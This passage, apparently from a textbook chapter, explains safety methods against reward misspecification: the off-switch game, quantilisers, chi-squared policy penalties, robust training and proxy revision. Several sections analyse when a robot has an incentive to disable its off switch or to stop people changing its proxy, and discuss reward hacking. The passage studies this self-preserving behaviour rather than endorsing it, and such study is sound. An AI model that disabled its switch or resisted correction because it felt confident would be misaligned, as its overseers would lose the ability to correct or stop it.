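| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, if the human never errs | Wait, if the human errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
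| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the human never errs, waiting lets the good plans go ahead and stops the bad ones. Its advantage over the robot's next best option is

Δ = the smaller of: P(good) × average value if good, and P(bad) × average loss if bad

At 80 per cent, these are 8 and 4, so Δ is 4. The advantage is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad, and zero when the robot is certain.

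A robot that is certain of the reward gains nothing by waiting for the human, and loses something if the human might make a mistake. In the last row of the table, such a robot does better to disable its switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot without uncertainty has reason to wait only if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a model where the human first communicates some preferences to the robot. With a fallible human, uncertainty was necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone, but it is not sufficient, as the third row shows.

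The human's decision must also depend on how good the plan is. A switch that lightning might trigger at random gives the robot no reason to wait, because being switched off would tell it nothing about the plan. When the robot's belief about the plan's value is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²,

Δ = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(override)

Responsiveness is the average increase in the chance that the human allows the plan for each unit increase in the plan's value. P(override) is the chance that the human reverses the choice the robot would have made alone. An uncertain robot with a discerning human should wait for the human's decision. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what to do and the toddler does not know what to do.

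### What happens when the robot is wrong about what is possible

Ryan Carey argued in 2018 that this incentive depends on the designer setting up the robot's uncertainty correctly. Suppose the plan is really worth −20, but the robot's prior allows only values of 5 and 10, with equal probability. The robot is uncertain about the plan's value, but its prior rules out the possibility that the plan is bad. It calculates an expected value of 7.5 for acting and 6.75 for waiting for a human who errs one time in ten, so it disables the switch. If the human presses the switch first, the robot learns nothing, because the press would be a mistake under every goal it considers.

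Nobody can check that a prior, however broad, includes a goal that nobody has managed to write down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not expect inverse reward design to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation of the goal. If a Lavaland robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, for example, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what the designer wants. Carey argued for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works correctly. Such systems would lose some of the appeal of the off-switch game, where the robot needs no separate rule requiring it to obey.

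The incentive also weakens as the robot learns. In the example, a robot whose human errs one time in ten stops waiting once it is about 95 per cent sure that the plan is good. This is reasonable if the confidence is justified, because waiting would only expose the plan to human error. But a robot that is confident for bad reasons is dangerous, because it stops accepting correction when it most needs to be corrected. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, use that source and only then decide what to do.

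A designer could keep the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In simulations, this strengthened the robot's incentive to wait for human approval but made it less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions it could choose from. Human approval can block bad proposals, but the robot still has to find good ones, which is harder when it distrusts its evidence about what people want.

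Both methods need a program that represents its uncertainty about the goal and takes that uncertainty into account when it plans. Training a neural network on a reward does not guarantee that it will do either, so limiting the optimisation is more practical for many current systems. Marklund and colleagues point out that these limits also restrict how much value a system can produce.

### Choosing at random from the best options

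Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser in 2016 as a less dangerous alternative to picking the highest-scoring option. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human operator might take. It ranks these actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to its original probability. With q = 0.01, it chooses from the top 1 per cent.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. So for any kind of cost that is never negative,

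average cost ≤ (1/q) × average cost under the trusted distribution

If one in a million of the operator's plans would cause a blackout, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. The designer doesn't have to know which plans are dangerous or why. Of all policies that make no action more than 1/q times as likely as the operator does, the quantiliser has the highest average proxy score.

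In Gans's example, the trusted distribution assigns a probability of 49 per cent each to replies A and B and 2 per cent to reply C, which is the worst reply and the most overrated.

| q | Chance of choosing C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.51 | 4% | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.800 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.400 |

At q = 0.1, the chance of choosing C is ten times its original value, which is exactly the limit. Quality falls below its starting value when q is less than about 0.064, so the designer still has to choose q well and cannot tell from the proxy which values are too small.

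Best-of-n provides a similar guarantee. It can choose an output only if that output appears among the n draws, so no output becomes more than n times as likely. A KL penalty sets no such limit, which is why it can fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

The drawback of this guarantee is that a quantiliser rarely chooses a plan that is very unlikely under its trusted distribution. If one plan in a million is brilliant, q = 0.01 raises the chance of choosing it to only 1 in 10,000. A rare action could also be so harmful that even a small multiple of its original probability is too much. These multiples compound over successive decisions, so a quantiliser that makes ten decisions in a row, each with q = 0.1, could make some sequences 10 billion times as likely as they were under the trusted distribution. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this compounding, but requires a trusted distribution of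 whole plans.

### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

Laidlaw and co-authors, who defined reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, also proposed a penalty for moving away from that policy. They measure the distance by chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average under the base policy of (new frequency / old frequency − 1)²

The frequencies are how often the agent takes each action in each state. The agent then maximises

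average proxy reward − λ√χ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring the ratio makes rare exploits expensive. Raising a probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred gives a χ² of about 100,000, even though the KL divergence is small.

Penalising √χ² also leads to a guarantee about the goal. Suppose the proxy and the goal have a correlation of r under the base policy, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages there. The goal is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let p be the new policy's average proxy score. The remainder can fall by at most √(χ² − p²), so

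change in the goal ≥ r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

The right-hand side is positive when p is greater than √(1 − r²) × √χ². When the correlation is weak, most of the policy's movement must therefore raise the proxy score. For example, p must be at least 92 per cent of √χ² when r = 0.4, but only 44 per cent when r = 0.9. Movement that doesn't raise the proxy score counts against the policy because it could be making the outcome worse for the goal.

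### Training against every correlated proxy

Liu and colleagues train an agent to maximise this lower bound. In effect, the agent maximises its score under the least favourable reward that has a correlation of r with the known proxy. In Gans's example, r is 0.88 and the base policy is the starting mix of replies.

| Policy | Average proxy score | Guaranteed change in quality | Actual change in quality |
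|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 0.64 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Always A | 0.62 | +0.11 | +0.16 |
| A 95.5% of the time, C 4.5% | 0.62 | +0.13 | +0.13 |

An agent that maximises the proxy always chooses C. The robust agent rejects this policy because C is so rare under the base policy that the correlation is weak evidence about C. Its best policy is the third, which uses C slightly more often than the base policy. The method treats relying on C as risky but does not establish that C is bad.

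Liu and colleagues tested the method in five settings. Three were the traffic, COVID and insulin simulators from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. In the fourth, a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy adds a bonus for going to the sprinkler. In the fifth, a reward model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy for training a language model, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the goal. The table gives average scores on the goal, where higher is better.

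| Setting | Base policy | Laidlaw and co-authors' penalty | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| COVID | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Language model | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 |

The robust policy beat the base policy in all five settings, but beat the simpler penalty in only two. The penalty had an advantage in this comparison because its strength had been chosen by looking at the goal, which a designer normally can't do. In the COVID simulator, the penalty still produced an outcome contrary to the goal by Laidlaw and co-authors' own test. Liu and colleagues also tried a variant of robust training that assumes the goal is a weighted sum of known features. It did better in both simulators where they tried it, scoring −675 in traffic and −9.9 in COVID.

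Robust training is meant to improve the worst case, and the gains there were much larger. In traffic, the worst-case score rose from about −19,600 with the penalty to −268 with robust training. However, the base policy's worst-case score is exactly 0, because it has not changed. All five robust policies scored below 0, so none was guaranteed to beat the base policy, and by the method's own criterion the agent should have kept the base policy. Only the variant with known features scored above 0, and only against goals built from the features in its proxy.

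The results also depend heavily on the choice of r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in each of four simulators. In 23 of the 36 cases, the robust policy scored below the base policy on the goal. In the traffic simulator, only r values of 0.3 and 0.4 beat the base policy. In theory, a low r should keep the agent close to the base policy, so it should do little damage. The losses therefore probably come from the training, which has to estimate how far the agent has moved. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of true scores, if the designer can get one.

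The worst case is unlimited in situations the base policy never visits, whatever the value of r, so under the theory the agent must never visit them. In practice, a neural network estimates the frequencies, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may miss rare situations. They found that training this network for longer made agents visit fewer unfamiliar situations in traffic and the tomato garden.

### Holding neglected attributes fixed

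Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider limiting what the robot may change rather than how far its policy may move. Their first remedy is to make the robot keep the attributes its proxy omits unchanged. If the proxy also values the remaining attributes correctly, given the current levels of the omitted ones, every gain on the proxy is an equal gain on the goal.

In the earlier example that starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), unlimited optimisation of the first two attributes lowers the goal score from 18 to 14.1. If the last two attributes are held at 6, the robot can raise the first two only to about 3.7, which gives a goal score of 19.5. This falls half a point short of the best possible score, 20, because the restriction rules out some worthwhile trades. The shortfall depends on the starting point, and from (1, 1, 5, 5) the restricted robot reaches the best state.

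It is difficult to tell the robot what to hold fixed, because a designer who could list all the neglected attributes could usually have included them in the reward. Researchers have instead tried penalising any large change to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do robustly. A penalty on all change also discourages useful change, and a robot could still do serious damage by changing one small thing.

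### Revising the proxy as the world changes

Their second remedy lets the human inspect the world at regular intervals and replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This does not help against a robot that wastes resources, because it might destroy most of a neglected attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy before the first inspection. The only sure protection against such a robot is to switch it off immediately.

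Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers a neglected attribute only as far as it must to raise one in the proxy. The human then chooses for the proxy the attributes that add most to the goal per extra unit of the shared limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any small improvement on this proxy also improves the goal, as long as the chosen attributes are strictly more valuable at the margin than the ones left out. The human updates the choice as the world changes. If the attributes started at (3, 3, 6, 6), the human would keep the first two in the proxy until all four reached 5, and then stop the robot at the best possible score.

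Revision can also get stuck. Suppose the world is at (3, 3, 3, 8.5) and the proxy can include only two attributes. The first three are equally valuable at the margin, so if the human picks any two of them, the robot might raise those by lowering the remaining one instead of the fourth. The goal's value then stays at about 17.5. Combining the remedies solves this. The human puts the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value in the proxy, and the robot holds the others fixed, so it has to take resources from the fourth attribute to raise one of the first three. Repeating this with new pairs leads to the best possible state.

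This guarantee holds only if a human knows which attributes matter most at each moment and can revise the proxy before the robot has changed the world much. An agent that helps gather this information would rely less on the human. Marklund and colleagues suggest that it could take feedback while people watch it work, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn about people's preferences from its surroundings.

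Revising the proxy also works only if the robot lets people change it. A robot that is certain its current proxy is right and expects people to make mistakes has a reason to stop them from changing it.
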